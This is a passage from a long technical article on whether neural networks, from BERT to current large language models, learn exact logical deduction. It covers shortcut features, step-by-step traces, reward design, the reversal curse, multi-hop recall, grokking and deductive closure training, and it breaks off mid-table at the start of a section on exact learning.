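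At depth 6, a model trained on the balanced problems scored 68.1% on label-priority problems, compared with 57.3% for the original model. The original model also scored lower on balanced problems (88.3%) than on ordinary rule-priority ones (95.5%). Zhang and colleagues say that only a reliance on the number of rules can explain this drop. But the model trained on balanced problems also did worse on them, scoring 94.4% compared with 97.0% on the ordinary ones. The balanced problems may therefore be slightly harder in themselves, in which case counting rules explains only part of the original model's drop.

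The number of rules is just one feature among many. More facts make a query more likely to follow, and longer rules make it less likely, since all of a rule's conditions have to hold. Zhang and colleagues measure a rule's length by counting its statements, including the conclusion, and treat a fact as a rule with one statement. The home-care example has two facts and three rules, which contain three, two and two statements, so the average length is 9/5, or 1.8.

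Features are more informative in combination, which makes them harder to remove. If a fraction p of a group of problems has the answer "true", and p is more than half, balancing keeps only a fraction 2(1 − p) of the group, so one has to generate 1/(2(1 − p)) problems for each one kept. The table shows this calculation for three features of the rule-priority problems.

| What is known about the problem | Answer is "true" | Problems needed |
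|---|---|---|
| 15 facts | 90.8% | 5.5 times as many |
| Also an average length of 2.65 to 2.75 | 97.5% | 20 times |
| Also 58 rules | 99.1% | 55.6 times |

These are only the features the researchers thought of. A network can pick up combinations that no one would think to look for, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that removing all of them from the training data is infeasible.

That conclusion applies to balancing one feature after another. Another approach is to train on pairs of problems that are almost identical but have different answers, for example because one lacks a rule that the proof needs. The two problems have nearly the same number of facts and rules and nearly the same average length, so none of these features helps much in telling them apart, and researchers don't have to list the features first.

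### Starting from the correct weights

Van den Broeck, who worked on SimpleLogic with Zhang, reports that stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights a little after each batch of examples, makes a network "un-learn" forward chaining even when its starting weights carry out the algorithm perfectly. This suggests that the problem is not just that ordinary training has trouble finding the correct weights.

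The evidence for this remarkable claim is thin. The claim appears on a single slide of a talk, labelled as a preview, without numbers or training details. Van den Broeck adds that "we don't understand what is going on".

One possible explanation is that the usual training objective rewards confidence as well as correctness. Even a network that gets every answer right can improve its score by becoming more certain, and statistical features offer an easy way to do that. Small changes could also spoil the hand-made weights, because they need extremely sharp attention and the formula for a rule's conclusion depends on the narrow gap between 2.2 and 2.4. These explanations are speculative, and a proper test would track which weights change first.

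If the result holds up, anyone who builds a procedure into a network by hand and then tries to improve the network with more training would have to freeze the relevant weights or keep checking that the procedure still works.

### Larger models and later work

The SimpleLogic experiments may not support general conclusions, because they used BERT, a small, old model, and required it to answer in a single pass.

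Van den Broeck answers "No, already 99% accurate" to the question of whether bigger transformers would solve the problem. This seems to mean that a model with 99% accuracy on its training distribution makes too few mistakes for training to correct, whatever its size. T5, another transformer of that period, did fail in the same way as BERT. But two solutions can be equally accurate on familiar problems and differ on unfamiliar ones, which this argument doesn't account for. *Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026) found that when models could reason for longer during training, their accuracy on out-of-distribution problems kept improving after their in-distribution accuracy had levelled off. So training may still change a model that is already 99% accurate.

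GPT-5.5's results on JustLogic suggest that large language models also depend less on simple shortcuts, but that test covers one known shortcut and cannot rule out others. In 2025, Van den Broeck's *Symbolic Reasoning in the Age of Large Language Models* still drew a similar contrast. It described deductive algorithms as correct on all problems but limited in scope, and transformers with chains of thought as correct on many problems and unlimited in scope.

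The most direct follow-up on single-pass deduction is Vompa and Tammet's *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026). They trained transformers on Horn clauses, which are definite clauses plus prohibitions, and taught the same models to solve problems both directly and with written steps. To discourage shortcuts, they added counterfactual examples, which are generally altered copies of a problem, like the pairs described above. Sufficiently deep models that could read the whole problem in both directions were nearly as accurate when answering directly as when writing out steps. This held for problems of different shapes and widths, but the models still needed written steps for proofs deeper than those in training.

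With better training data and more layers, a model that answers in one pass can therefore come much closer to correct deduction than BERT did, at least at depths similar to those in training. Its failure at greater depths is to be expected if each layer does a limited number of steps, although the depth at which failure begins does not follow from the TC0 theorem alone.

Models that write out their steps can sometimes generalize much further beyond their training. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) trained a transformer to follow a chain of 12 items to its end, using reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer. Every training problem needed at most four steps, but the trained model solved all the test problems, including those that needed 11, by following the chain one step at a time. This task is much easier than SimpleLogic, where a rule may need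 three conditions from different parts of the problem, but the result shows that a transformer can learn a general procedure without being given the intermediate steps. Retraining on SimpleLogic with reasoning traces is a closer test of whether written steps would have helped BERT.

Other successes depend on more help from the designers. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) proves that a one-layer transformer whose weights all start at zero can learn to reason forward and backward through trees, and that it generalises well to new trees. But during training the model is given the correct result of every step, whereas BERT was given only "true" or "false" for the whole problem. *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning* (2025) reports near-perfect accuracy on out-of-distribution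 problems in a synthetic mathematical task where standard chain of thought failed. Its network can repeat its computation more times on harder inputs, stores intermediate results as discrete values, and can correct its own errors. Training also supervises the internal steps, so someone must know the right algorithm beforehand.

Help from a network's designers does not guarantee success either. Hitzler and colleagues tried to teach LSTMs, an older kind of network, a simple logic that ordinary programs handle efficiently. Some versions received intermediate results from a hand-built reasoner, but the networks did only slightly better than random guessing. In a second project, a network had to produce all the consequences of a set of statements, each made up of a subject, a relation and an object. An earlier study had reported promising results, but it scored the parts of each statement separately,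 and much of its score seems to have come from the filler added to make all inputs the same length. When Hitzler and colleagues required whole statements to be correct, accuracy was below 10%.

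## Training models to write out each step

BERT had to get from a SimpleLogic problem to its answer in one pass, and its training data told it only whether each answer was true or false. The obvious alternative is to change the task, so that the model learns to write one step of forward chaining at a time. Every training problem then comes with a full trace. In the home-care example, the trace for query D could read:

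```
Facts: A, B. If A and B then C. New fact: C.
Facts: A, B, C. If C then D. New fact: D.
Facts: A, B, C, D. Answer: yes.
```

The model still learns by predicting the next word, but the predictions are easier. After "Facts: A, B, C", it only has to find a rule whose conditions are all on the list and copy it out. Counting rules also becomes less useful, because the number of rules says a lot about whether a query follows but almost nothing about which fact comes next. (It could still bias the decision to stop, since a problem with few rules runs out of applicable ones sooner.)

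### SimpleLogic again, with traces

György and colleagues tested training with step-by-step traces on the rule-priority and label-priority problems that had exposed BERT's shortcuts. They trained a ten-layer transformer from scratch on rule-priority problems, with traces in one condition and only answers in the other. The problems were somewhat smaller than the originals, with 5 to 20 adjectives, up to 40 rules and a depth of at most 6. A program generated new problems throughout training and produced each trace by running forward chaining until it reached the query or could add nothing more. The vocabulary consisted of 150 adjectives and a handful of other tokens, including one that meant "no other facts can be proven", so language was not an obstacle.

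When trained to write out each step, the model scored 100% on new rule-priority problems and 99.9% on label-priority ones, much better than it did without the steps. BERT had been close to guessing on the deepest label-priority problems.

This is good evidence that much of BERT's trouble came from what it was trained to do. But 99.9% accuracy is not exact learning, as György and colleagues point out. The model made one or two mistakes on their 2,048 test problems. Even the perfect score doesn't prove exact learning, since a model that gets one problem in 1,000 wrong still has about a 13% chance of getting all 2,048 right.

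The experiment also left out the direction that was hardest for BERT, training on label-priority problems and testing on rule-priority ones. György and colleagues report results only for models trained on rule-priority problems. Their test problems were no deeper than the training problems, so the experiment did not test whether the models could handle longer proofs.

And the traces came from a hand-written program. The researchers supplied the procedure, and the network only had to learn to carry it out. (Other work takes this further and trains networks on a program's individual actions on an external memory.)

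### What a small model learns inside

Researchers can examine the inside of a small enough network to learn what it is doing, which a high score doesn't reveal. Maltoni and Ferrara (2026) did this in *Deductive Logic in Language Models*, using a simpler kind of problem. Each problem lists five rules in random order, each with one condition, such as "A gives B", and the model must determine whether one letter leads to another. The chain can take up to five steps. In the trace, the model writes the rules in the order it uses them, followed by a 1 or a 0.

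The smallest model had two layers, each with a single attention head, and about 144,000 weights. After training on 3,072 examples, it got essentially all of 1,024 new ones right, with a single wrong token counted as a failure. The generator can produce about 469 billion different problems, so the model could not have memorised them.

Suppose the query is whether A leads to F, and the model has just written "A gives". The first layer has already copied each rule's condition onto its conclusion, so the B in "A gives B" is labeled A. The second layer searches for a conclusion labeled A, finds B, and writes it. The model then searches for a rule whose condition is B. When the chain is complete, it checks whether F is among the conclusions it has written.

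This search-and-copy mechanism is called an induction head. Ordinary language models also have induction heads, which continue patterns that occurred earlier in a text. Maltoni and Ferrara measured the mechanism's precision on 4,096 new problems. On average, 99.2% of the attention went to the right place when the model was completing a rule, and 99.8% when the model was choosing the next rule.

So the model does follow the rules, at least for chains this simple. It learned the parts of the procedure at different times. In one training run, it wrote every chain correctly by about the 50th pass through the data, but its final 1 or 0 was right only 54.7% of the time. It learned the last check about 15 passes later. But only about 20% of training runs with the smallest model succeeded within 250 passes, compared with 80% for a larger one.

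Even a six-layer model trained on 150,000 examples with answers alone did no better than guessing on new problems. It got nearly all the training problems right, so it had memorised them. An earlier version of the data had an accidental flaw: problems with the answer "no" always contained one more distinct letter than problems with the answer "yes". A small model trained on answers alone learned to count the letters, and Maltoni and Ferrara found no induction heads in it. A model trained with traces behaved much like the one described above, although it could have used the same shortcut. BERT's reliance on the number of rules was a similar mistake, but researchers had to infer it from the model's scores.

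How much a trace helps depends on the order of its steps. Maltoni and Ferrara also used trees with 16 nodes, in which every node except the root has one parent and no node has more than two children. The model had to write the path between the root and a given leaf. Going up from the leaf is easy because each step requires only looking up the current node's parent. Going down from the root is harder because the model has to choose the right child at the first step, which requires already knowing the rest of the path. A two-layer model reached 99.7% accuracy after two passes through the data when writing the path upwards, but only 54% after 50 passes when writing it downwards.

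A six-layer model learned to write out the path down a tree to a leaf with 99.9% accuracy. Its layers traced the path upwards from the leaf before the model wrote anything. The written path did not spell out this procedure, but it still helped with training because the last nodes on the path are the easiest to predict. The model learned those first and built up to the harder ones.

### What gradient descent can provably learn

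The theorems about Turing machines show that suitable weights exist. Two papers from 2025 prove that gradient descent finds such weights for certain multi-step problems.

*Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* uses the same kind of tree problem. Its transformer has only one layer, but it learns to write the path from root to leaf because it first writes the path from leaf to root and then reverses it. Two attention heads specialize during training without being assigned roles. One looks up the next node, and the other tracks the direction and switches it at the root.

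The proof shows that the error gets as close to zero as one likes with enough training. It also covers trees of other shapes and sizes, as long as they use node names from the training data, though they may need longer training. That is close to exact learning on a limited set of problems. But the assumptions are strong:

- The model trains on an unlimited supply of perfectly regular trees of one depth.
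- Each node name has a vector at right angles to all the others, so the model cannot confuse two names.
- The researchers fix most of the network in a suitable form beforehand and train only the remaining weights.

Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, study what happens when problems get longer. Each problem gives a starting value and a list of equations, and each equation applies an action to one variable to get the next. For example, the values could be positions on a six-position dial and the actions turns of the dial. The model writes down the value of each variable in order.

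For actions like turns, where exactly one action leads from any given value to any other, Huang and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer trained on problems of one and two steps can also solve much longer ones. The guaranteed length grows like dᶜ, where d is the number of words in the vocabulary and c is a constant between 0 and 1. The theorem doesn't give a value for c. Ignoring other constants, a vocabulary of 50,000 would give about 220 steps if c is 0.5 but only about 3 if c is 0.1. In their experiments, a model trained on problems of length 5 was almost perfect at length 160.

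At each step, the model has to find the next equation and the current value in the text. A longer problem contains more irrelevant equations, and each takes a little attention, so a model that puts 99% of its attention in the right places on short problems may fail on long ones. In the proof, training on turns concentrates attention enough to prevent this.

When the actions can rearrange the values in any way, the proof guarantees success only up to twice the training length. Huang and colleagues attribute this partly to mistakes that happen to give the right answer. Many different rearrangements take the value 2 to the value 5, so a model that looks at the wrong equation can still write the right value, and training then does less to correct it. This can't be the whole explanation in their experiments, because it happens nearly as often with turns of the dial. A randomly chosen wrong equation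 gives the right value one time in six for turns of the dial and one time in five for rearrangements of five values. The proof also points to another cause. With rearrangements, the network comes to weigh the action much more heavily than the current value, which makes it harder to keep attention balanced between the two.

The remedy is to train the model on its own solutions. A model that had learned problems of length 5 solved problems of length 10, trained on those solutions, and then did the same at lengths 20 and 40. After three rounds, it was nearly perfect at length 160. This works because the model still answers almost all problems correctly when their length doubles. With bigger jumps, it would make more mistakes and then train on them.

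Tracking rearrangements of five values is among the hardest problems in a class called NC1, which contains TC0 and which most theorists believe is larger. If they are right, no log-precision transformer can do it for inputs of every length in a single pass, so models trained by gradient descent have learned a task that requires written steps. Deduction with definite clauses is probably harder still.

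Real models differ greatly from this setting. Huang and colleagues train the two parts of their single layer separately and update only a small part of the attention weights. They also give the model the correct earlier values during the initial training, and their guarantees hold for very large vocabularies. Large language models have many layers, train all their weights together, and learn from text not arranged into equations. Neither paper deals with rules that need several conditions, which make definite clauses hard to handle in a few parallel rounds.

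### Synthetic proofs for large models

A large language model has already learned a good deal about logic and language before anyone trains it on proofs. In *Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Principled Synthetic Logic Corpus*, Morishita, Morio and colleagues (2024) generated a collection of 100,000 proofs, called FLDx2, and used it to further train Llama 3.1, a leading open-weight model at the time. Given some facts and a hypothesis, the model has to write the steps that prove or disprove the hypothesis, or conclude that the facts don't settle it.

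The proofs are designed to give the model as few shortcuts as possible. Their content combines words at random from a vocabulary of about 100,000, so the model can't tie a rule to particular subjects. There are about 50 inference rules, from basic ones to familiar derived ones such as "if A implies B, then not-B implies not-A". Proofs take one to eight steps, and each logical form has dozens of English wordings.

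FLDx2 also contains rules whose conditions are only partly met. If a proof uses the rule "A gives C", the generator may add the rule "A and B give C" without supplying B. A model trained only on correct proofs never learns when not to draw a conclusion, and the researchers had noticed in early experiments that models often drew a rule's conclusion when one of its conditions was missing.

For the version of Llama with 70 billion weights, the average score on nine logic tests rose from 57.4% to 66.1%. The gains varied a lot:

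| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| RobustLR | 49.6% | 81.6% |
| LogicNLI | 34.9% | 50.9% |
| FOLIO | 58.9% | 66.7% |
| AR-LSAT | 21.5% | 25.0% |
| bAbI (deduction) | 83.8% | 83.5% |

The extra training corrected some very simple mistakes. Before it, the model was told that Jessica is a cat and that cats are afraid of sheep, along with some irrelevant facts, and answered that it was unknown whether Jessica is afraid of sheep. Average scores also rose by about 3 points in mathematics and 6 in programming.

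Morishita and colleagues then trained the smaller model, with 8 billion weights, on other collections and on versions of FLDx2 that each lacked one feature. These comparisons show more clearly where the gains came from.

| Extra training | Average on logic tests |
|---|---|
| None | 42.8% |
| PARARULE-Plus | 43.7% |
| RuleTaker | 46.8% |
| FLDx2 without near misses or other irrelevant statements | 49.9% |
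| FLDx2 with only the basic "if … then" inference rules | 50.4% |
| FLDx2 with only one-step proofs | 51.5% |
| FLD, an earlier version | 51.6% |
| FLDx2 | 52.2% |

Training on PARARULE-Plus, another collection of synthetic logic problems, hardly helped, so practice with this type of question can't explain the gains by itself. Training on only the basic rules produced about four fifths of the improvement. Because the tests also involve other kinds of inference, this result suggests that the benefits extend to rule types missing from the extra training, although the model's original training probably included those rules.

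Training on proofs of up to eight steps raised the average score by only 0.7 points over training on one-step proofs. Practice with single steps may be enough for longer proofs, or the tests may contain few long proofs. Either way, these scores can't show whether the training would help with a proof of 20 steps.

As a side effect of the training, the many made-up facts in FLDx2 seem to have displaced real ones. Morishita and colleagues had to use a training method that keeps the weights close to their original values. Without it, the models did worse overall than with no extra training.

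### Rewarding the answer

FLDx2 teaches a model to reproduce traces that a program has written, whereas in reinforcement learning the model writes its own. In the usual procedure, which *ReSyn* (2026) describes, the model produces several solutions to the same problem, and a program called a verifier gives each one a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. Training then makes the rewarded solutions more likely and the others less likely. Some versions add a small reward for following the required format.

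Logic problems suit this method because a program can keep generating new ones along with their answers. Logic-RL and SynLogic, both from 2025, applied the method to automatically checked logic problems. Because nobody has to write out traces in advance, the model can learn a procedure that works better for it than forward chaining.

Reinforcement learning can also produce procedures that work at greater depths, as in the chain-following experiment described earlier, but that task has only one kind of rule. One could check whether the gains carry over to new kinds of rule by leaving modus tollens out of training and then testing on problems that need it.

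The main objection to rewarding correct answers is that it also reinforces flawed derivations that happen to reach them. Suppose that 60% of a model's derivations for true-or-false questions are valid, and the rest reach a random answer. Half of the flawed ones will be right by luck, so 80% of all derivations earn the reward, and a quarter of those are flawed. GPT-5.5's results on ProLong show how this could happen in practice. On the deepest problems, fewer than half of its correct "unprovable" answers identified the missing fact, but all of them would earn the same reward.

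Rewarding correct answers still favours valid reasoning on average, because a valid derivation always earns the reward and a random one earns it half the time. The advantage over a good shortcut is much smaller. If counting the rules in a problem gives the right answer 95% of the time, switching to valid reasoning raises the average reward only from 0.95 to 1, and a half-learned procedure that makes more mistakes than the shortcut would lower it. Asking for more than a yes or no would help, because the solution to a logic grid puzzle is harder to guess than the answer to a true-or-false question.

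### Rewarding the steps

Another response is to check the derivation and reward it as well as the answer. In *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026), the model writes a free-form analysis and then a structured proof. Each step of the proof must list the earlier statements it uses, its conclusion, and the single rule of logic that connects them. The last step in the home-care example would list C and rule 2 as premises, D as the conclusion, and modus ponens as the rule. A formal verifier can check this without interpreting English. The system also records which steps depend on which, so that training can favour proofs that support the chosen answer over lists of true but irrelevant statements.

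*VeriLogic* (2026) has the model argue for a statement and also for its negation, with a separate proof for each. The model gets separate rewards for its final answer and its format. It gets further rewards if each argument reaches a verdict that fits the correct answer, if the verifier accepts the argument's proof, and if the argument, proof and final answer agree. A model that guesses correctly still gets some reward, but less than one that gives a correct answer with a valid proof.

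I think this answers the objection well where a proof exists. The verifier needs the problem in formal notation, but synthetic problems are already written that way. Nothing checks the model's free-form analysis, so the model may still find the answer by a shortcut and construct the proof afterwards. Even then, it has to learn to construct valid proofs to earn the full reward, which is much closer to the skill we want.

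Problems with the answer "unknown" are harder, because there is no proof to check. *VeriLogic* does not count two failed proofs as evidence that the answer is unknown, since the model may not have looked hard enough. To earn a reward for more than the verdict, the model would have to show that the facts and rules leave the matter open. It could do this by describing two situations in which all the premises hold, one where the statement is true and one where it is false, like the situations in which Ann does and does not draw an army pension. For problems this small, a program can check such a pair as easily as it can check a proof.

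## Combining facts that are stored in a model's weights

All of these training methods put the facts and rules in the prompt. People also ask language models questions whose premises are not in the prompt, such as which element's atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death. To answer, a model has to recall from its training that Tesla died at 86 and that element 86 is radon. The deduction is trivial given both facts, but models are much worse at it when the facts are stored only in their weights.

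If the facts are in the prompt, attention can find the sentence about Tesla, pick out the number, and then look for a sentence about element 86. A fact learned in training has no such sentence, because training has only adjusted the weights so that "86" is a likely continuation of text about Tesla's age at death. A model that answers immediately must recall the two facts in the right order, with Tesla's age in an earlier layer and the element in a later one. If only the early layers can get from 86 to radon, the model can't use a number it recalls in a later layer. Writing "86" down first avoids this, because the next pass can read it.

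### The reversal curse

Recall can fail even when a question needs only one fact. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". (Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of texts.) The name always came before the description for 30 of the facts, and always after it for another 30. Each fact appeared in 30 different wordings. The training data also included 30 facts in both orders, so the model had examples of reversed statements.

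| Order in training | Questions in the same order | Questions in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is low partly because a description is harder to match exactly than a name. When Berglund and colleagues gave the model a description from the name-first group, it scored zero and assigned the correct name no more probability than a random one.

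When "A is B" was in the prompt, GPT-3 correctly inferred "B is A" 100% of the time, and even the smallest version did so at least 96% of the time. But learning "A is B" in training did not teach the model "B is A".

GPT-4 showed a similar asymmetry with real people. It could name a parent for 79% of 1,000 celebrities, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This evidence is weaker because the researchers did not know what was in GPT-4's training data, and OpenAI may have trained the model to avoid questions about private individuals.

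*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) attributes the reversal curse to training in one direction. Training on "A is B" teaches a model to predict B from A, but doesn't directly train it to predict A from B, which the reverse question requires.

Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) proposed an early remedy in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*. They trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping the words within names and other chosen phrases in their original order. They argue that more data alone would not be enough, since many facts are so rare that even the whole internet may state them in only one order.

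More recently, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* that ordinary next-word training still gave almost 0% accuracy on reversed facts in four tests. Training models to fill in hidden words helped a lot. On the invented celebrities, it raised accuracy to 45% for Gemma 3, a model with 4 billion weights, and to 86% for a version of BERT. But accuracy fell back to 0% if the training never hid the name that the reversed question asks for. Inside the models, a fact and its reverse also looked no more closely related than certain other pairs of facts. This suggests that the models stored two separate entries instead of one fact and a general way of reversing it, although the researchers tested only for simple, linear relationships.

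Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, got a small Llama model to reverse some facts without training it on the reversed versions. They trained it on facts such as "The name of Alice's husband is Bob", along with near-tautologies such as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob". Its accuracy on questions like "Who is Bob's wife?" rose from about 0% to 50%. Accuracy was nearly perfect when the "names" were single-token numbers but only about 10% for names of three tokens, which suggests that the model had not learned that marriage works both ways. The model also tended to learn a shortcut, repeating the name in the question and answering that Bob's wife is Bob.

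### Recalling two facts in a row

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) tested whether models can chain two facts that they learned separately. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and three smaller models on invented facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", then asked which city Russ's spouse was born in. For 450 of the 693 pairs of facts, the training data also contained the combined question and its answer, both with and without written reasoning steps. For the other 243, it contained only the separate facts.

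On those 243 chains, all four models did well when they wrote out the intermediate step. Without it, they did no better than chance, even though they had learned each fact individually and been given hundreds of examples of the same kind of combination.

The models had some success when both facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. Their success with facts in the prompt is good evidence that they can combine facts without writing anything down. The same-document result is more ambiguous, because a model trained on "Russ", "Hay" and "Showing" together can learn to associate Russ directly with Showing.

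Models can also sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. For example, Balesni and colleagues trained Llama 3 on the invented fact that a fictional person's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language. Without writing out intermediate steps, the model answered about 20% of such questions correctly on average. It had learned only about 65% of the real facts, so it correctly answered roughly a third of the questions for which it had learned both facts.

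Newer models are much better at combining real facts. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, used questions like the one about Tesla, and required an immediate answer. A three-fact question might ask for the flower of the US state whose place in the order of joining the union equals Pushkin's age at death. (Pushkin died at 37, the 37th state was Nebraska, and its flower is the goldenrod.)

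| Model | Two facts | Three facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Guessing the most common answer would score below 5%, and no model did clearly better than chance with four facts. Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning mode can't be switched off, so Greenblatt used a workaround, and estimates a slightly under 10% chance that hidden reasoning substantially inflated its scores. The figures for Opus and Gemini come from prompts that ended by counting from 1 to 300, which adds no information about the answer but gives the model more positions at which to compute in parallel. Without the counting, Gemini scored 46% and 18%.

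Claude Opus 4.5 recalled 99.7% of the individual facts and answered 96.8% of the questions correctly when it could reason in writing, but without written steps it did worse than Opus 4. When Greenblatt put tables of the relevant facts in the prompt and repeated the question several times, Opus 4.5 correctly answered every two- and three-fact question and more than 75% of the four-fact questions, still without written steps. So one forward pass has enough layers for three lookups in the prompt, and most of the difficulty comes from retrieving facts from the weights.

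These models are about a year old, and their successors probably do better. Tests on real facts can also overstate this ability, since the training data may have mentioned those facts in many combinations. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, avoided this problem by training small GPT-2 models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. The models correctly answered 97% of questions about single facts, but only about 1% of questions that required combining facts, such as when someone's closest friend was born.

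Karmim and colleagues then added statements that combined two facts, but only for some of the people. Accuracy on new questions about those people rose to as much as 76%. In all nine versions of the experiment, it stayed at 1% or 2% for everyone else. Even the 76% may not reflect much reasoning, because the added statements could have taught the models the combined facts directly.

### Training long past perfect accuracy

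*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) found that a transformer can learn to chain stored facts if it is trained for long enough. The model had eight layers and learned 20 facts about each of 2,000 invented entities. Real-life equivalents would be "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964". The training data also included many combined facts, such as "Barack's wife was born in 1964", but the researchers held some of these back for testing.

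After about 14,000 training steps, the model got over 99% of the training data right but at most 9% of the new combinations. Wang and colleagues kept training it, and after about 50 times as many steps it got almost all the new combinations right. Researchers call this delayed generalization "grokking".

To find out what had changed, the researchers replaced parts of the model's internal activity with activity from a slightly different question and checked whether the answer changed. At first, the model seemed to have memorised each combined fact separately. After the long training, it worked in two stages. The lower layers combined "Barack" and "wife" to get Michelle, and the upper layers combined Michelle and "born" to get 1964.

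The model probably came to use the two-stage method because it needs less storage than memorising. The training data had 7.2 combined facts for every single fact, so memorising everything meant storing 8.2 items per single fact. The two-stage method stores at most two copies of each single fact, one in the lower layers and one in the upper layers. Training included a penalty on large weights, which favours the method that stores less. With 18 combined facts per single fact, the model learned to handle new combinations almost as quickly as it memorised those in the training data.

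However, 5% of the single facts never appeared in any combination during training. The model got none of the combinations of these facts right, even after 2 million steps, because the upper layers store a fact only if training requires it there. If no training example uses "Michelle was born in 1964" as the second half of a combination, the fact stays in the lower layers, where the second stage can't use it.

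This fits the other experiments well. The models of Balesni and Karmim failed to combine invented facts that had also appeared only on their own. But facts about Scala have probably been the second half of many combinations in ordinary text, which could be why Llama sometimes succeeded with them. If so, Llama should fail when the first fact is real and the second is invented.

But having the facts in the right layers isn't enough. Balesni and colleagues trained only the lower layers on who was married to whom and only the higher layers on where the spouses were born, and accuracy without written steps stayed at chance. They suggest that a model represents "Hay" differently when it is the answer to one lookup than when it is the starting point for another. The birthplace may then be in the right layer but linked to a different representation of "Hay" from the one the first lookup produces.

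Wang and colleagues also found that the model could compare two people's ages, even using facts that had never appeared in a comparison during training. It could look up both ages at the same time in the same layers, so it did not need a second copy of the facts. The failure is therefore specific to chaining, which a proof deeper than one step requires. Sharing weights between layers improved chaining because the upper layers could then use facts that the lower layers had learned.

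A follow-up, *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026), studied transformers with shared weights and found that the link between delayed generalization and the two-stage method is weaker than it first seemed. On familiar kinds of problems, a model used the same reasoning path before and after its late improvement. Some models improved late without using the two-stage method, and others used the method without improving late. A sudden rise in test accuracy therefore does not prove that a model has learned to chain facts.

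### Deductive closure training

Another approach is to deduce conclusions during training and store them in the model's weights. Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024) did this in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*. The deductive closure of a set of statements is everything that follows from them. They had a model work out some of this closure and then trained it on those conclusions.

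The method starts from a seed statement, which can come from a trusted source or from the model itself. The model writes statements that follow from the seed and statements that contradict it, and estimates how likely each one is to be true. The method then considers every way of labelling the statements true or false. If the seed is true, everything that follows from it must be true and everything that contradicts it must be false. The method picks the most probable labelling that meets this condition and trains the model on the statements labelled true.

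Suppose the seed is "Meiji was the last emperor of Japan", to which the model gives a probability of 0.6. It also writes a contradicting statement, "Hirohito was a later emperor of Japan", and gives that 0.9. Both can't be true, which leaves three options:

| Meiji was the last | Hirohito came later | Score |
|---|---|---|
| True | False | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 |
| False | True | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 |
| False | False | 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 |

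The second option wins, so what the model knows about Hirohito corrects its mistake about Meiji.

Akyürek and colleagues tried this on the version of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights. The method used only statements that the model had generated, and it raised the model's accuracy at judging factual claims from 71.7% to 83.5%. Without the consistency step, accuracy reached only 77.5%. The model also contradicted itself less often, accepting both of two similar claims when only one was true 19% of the time, down from 34%.

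Deductive closure training also helped Llama use new facts. After ordinary fine-tuning on ten new facts, the model correctly answered under 1% of questions that required combining a new fact with others, compared with up to 42% after deductive closure training. With 1,000 new facts, the figures were 4% and 15%.

It also partly overcame the reversal curse. After training on statements that named celebrities' parents, accuracy on the reversed questions was 48%, compared with 2% for ordinary fine-tuning, although accuracy in the original direction was 7 points lower. For descriptions of people, accuracy on the reversed questions was only 11% and 16%. The method works because the model can easily reverse a statement that is in its prompt, and it then trains on the reversed statement.

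The model could learn the consequences of its own mistakes. If it had given the statement about Hirohito a probability of only 0.3, the top row of the table would have had the highest score, 0.42. The model would then have trained on the claim that Meiji was the last emperor and on anything it had derived from that claim, such as that Japan has had no emperor since 1912. These claims would be consistent with each other but false. When the seed comes from a trusted source, the method treats it as certainly true, so an error in the source spreads in the same way. The experiment with new facts demonstrates this, because those facts were deliberately false. Akyürek and colleagues acknowledge that their method could perpetuate a model's errors, and that someone could use it to make misinformation more consistent.

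There are also too many conclusions to store. Akyürek and colleagues generated only the direct consequences of each seed. The 2,000 entities in Wang's experiment had 40,000 facts, which give about 800,000 chains of two facts and 16 million chains of three. A system that uses forward chaining stores only the 40,000 facts and can derive any of the conclusions on demand.

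## The argument for exact learning

Traces, rewards for valid steps and deductive closure training all made models more accurate, but none produced a large model that is known to be right every time. In a June 2025 position paper, György and colleagues at Google DeepMind blame the training objective. Developers train networks to do well on average, and a network can do extremely well on average without deducing soundly. György and colleagues want researchers to aim instead for exact learning, which means being correct on every well-formed input.

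Perfect accuracy is a reasonable goal in deduction because the facts and rules determine the right answer to every well-formed problem, including problems that nobody has posed yet. It is also possible, since forward chaining achieves it. It would be an odd goal for a network that recognises faces in photographs, because only examples define the right answers there.

### Average loss and worst-case loss

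A loss function ℓ scores a model's answer. In the simplest version, a correct answer costs 0 and a wrong one costs 1. If x is an input, y an acceptable answer and θ the model's weights, the two objectives are:

| | Statistical learning | Exact learning |
|---|---|---|
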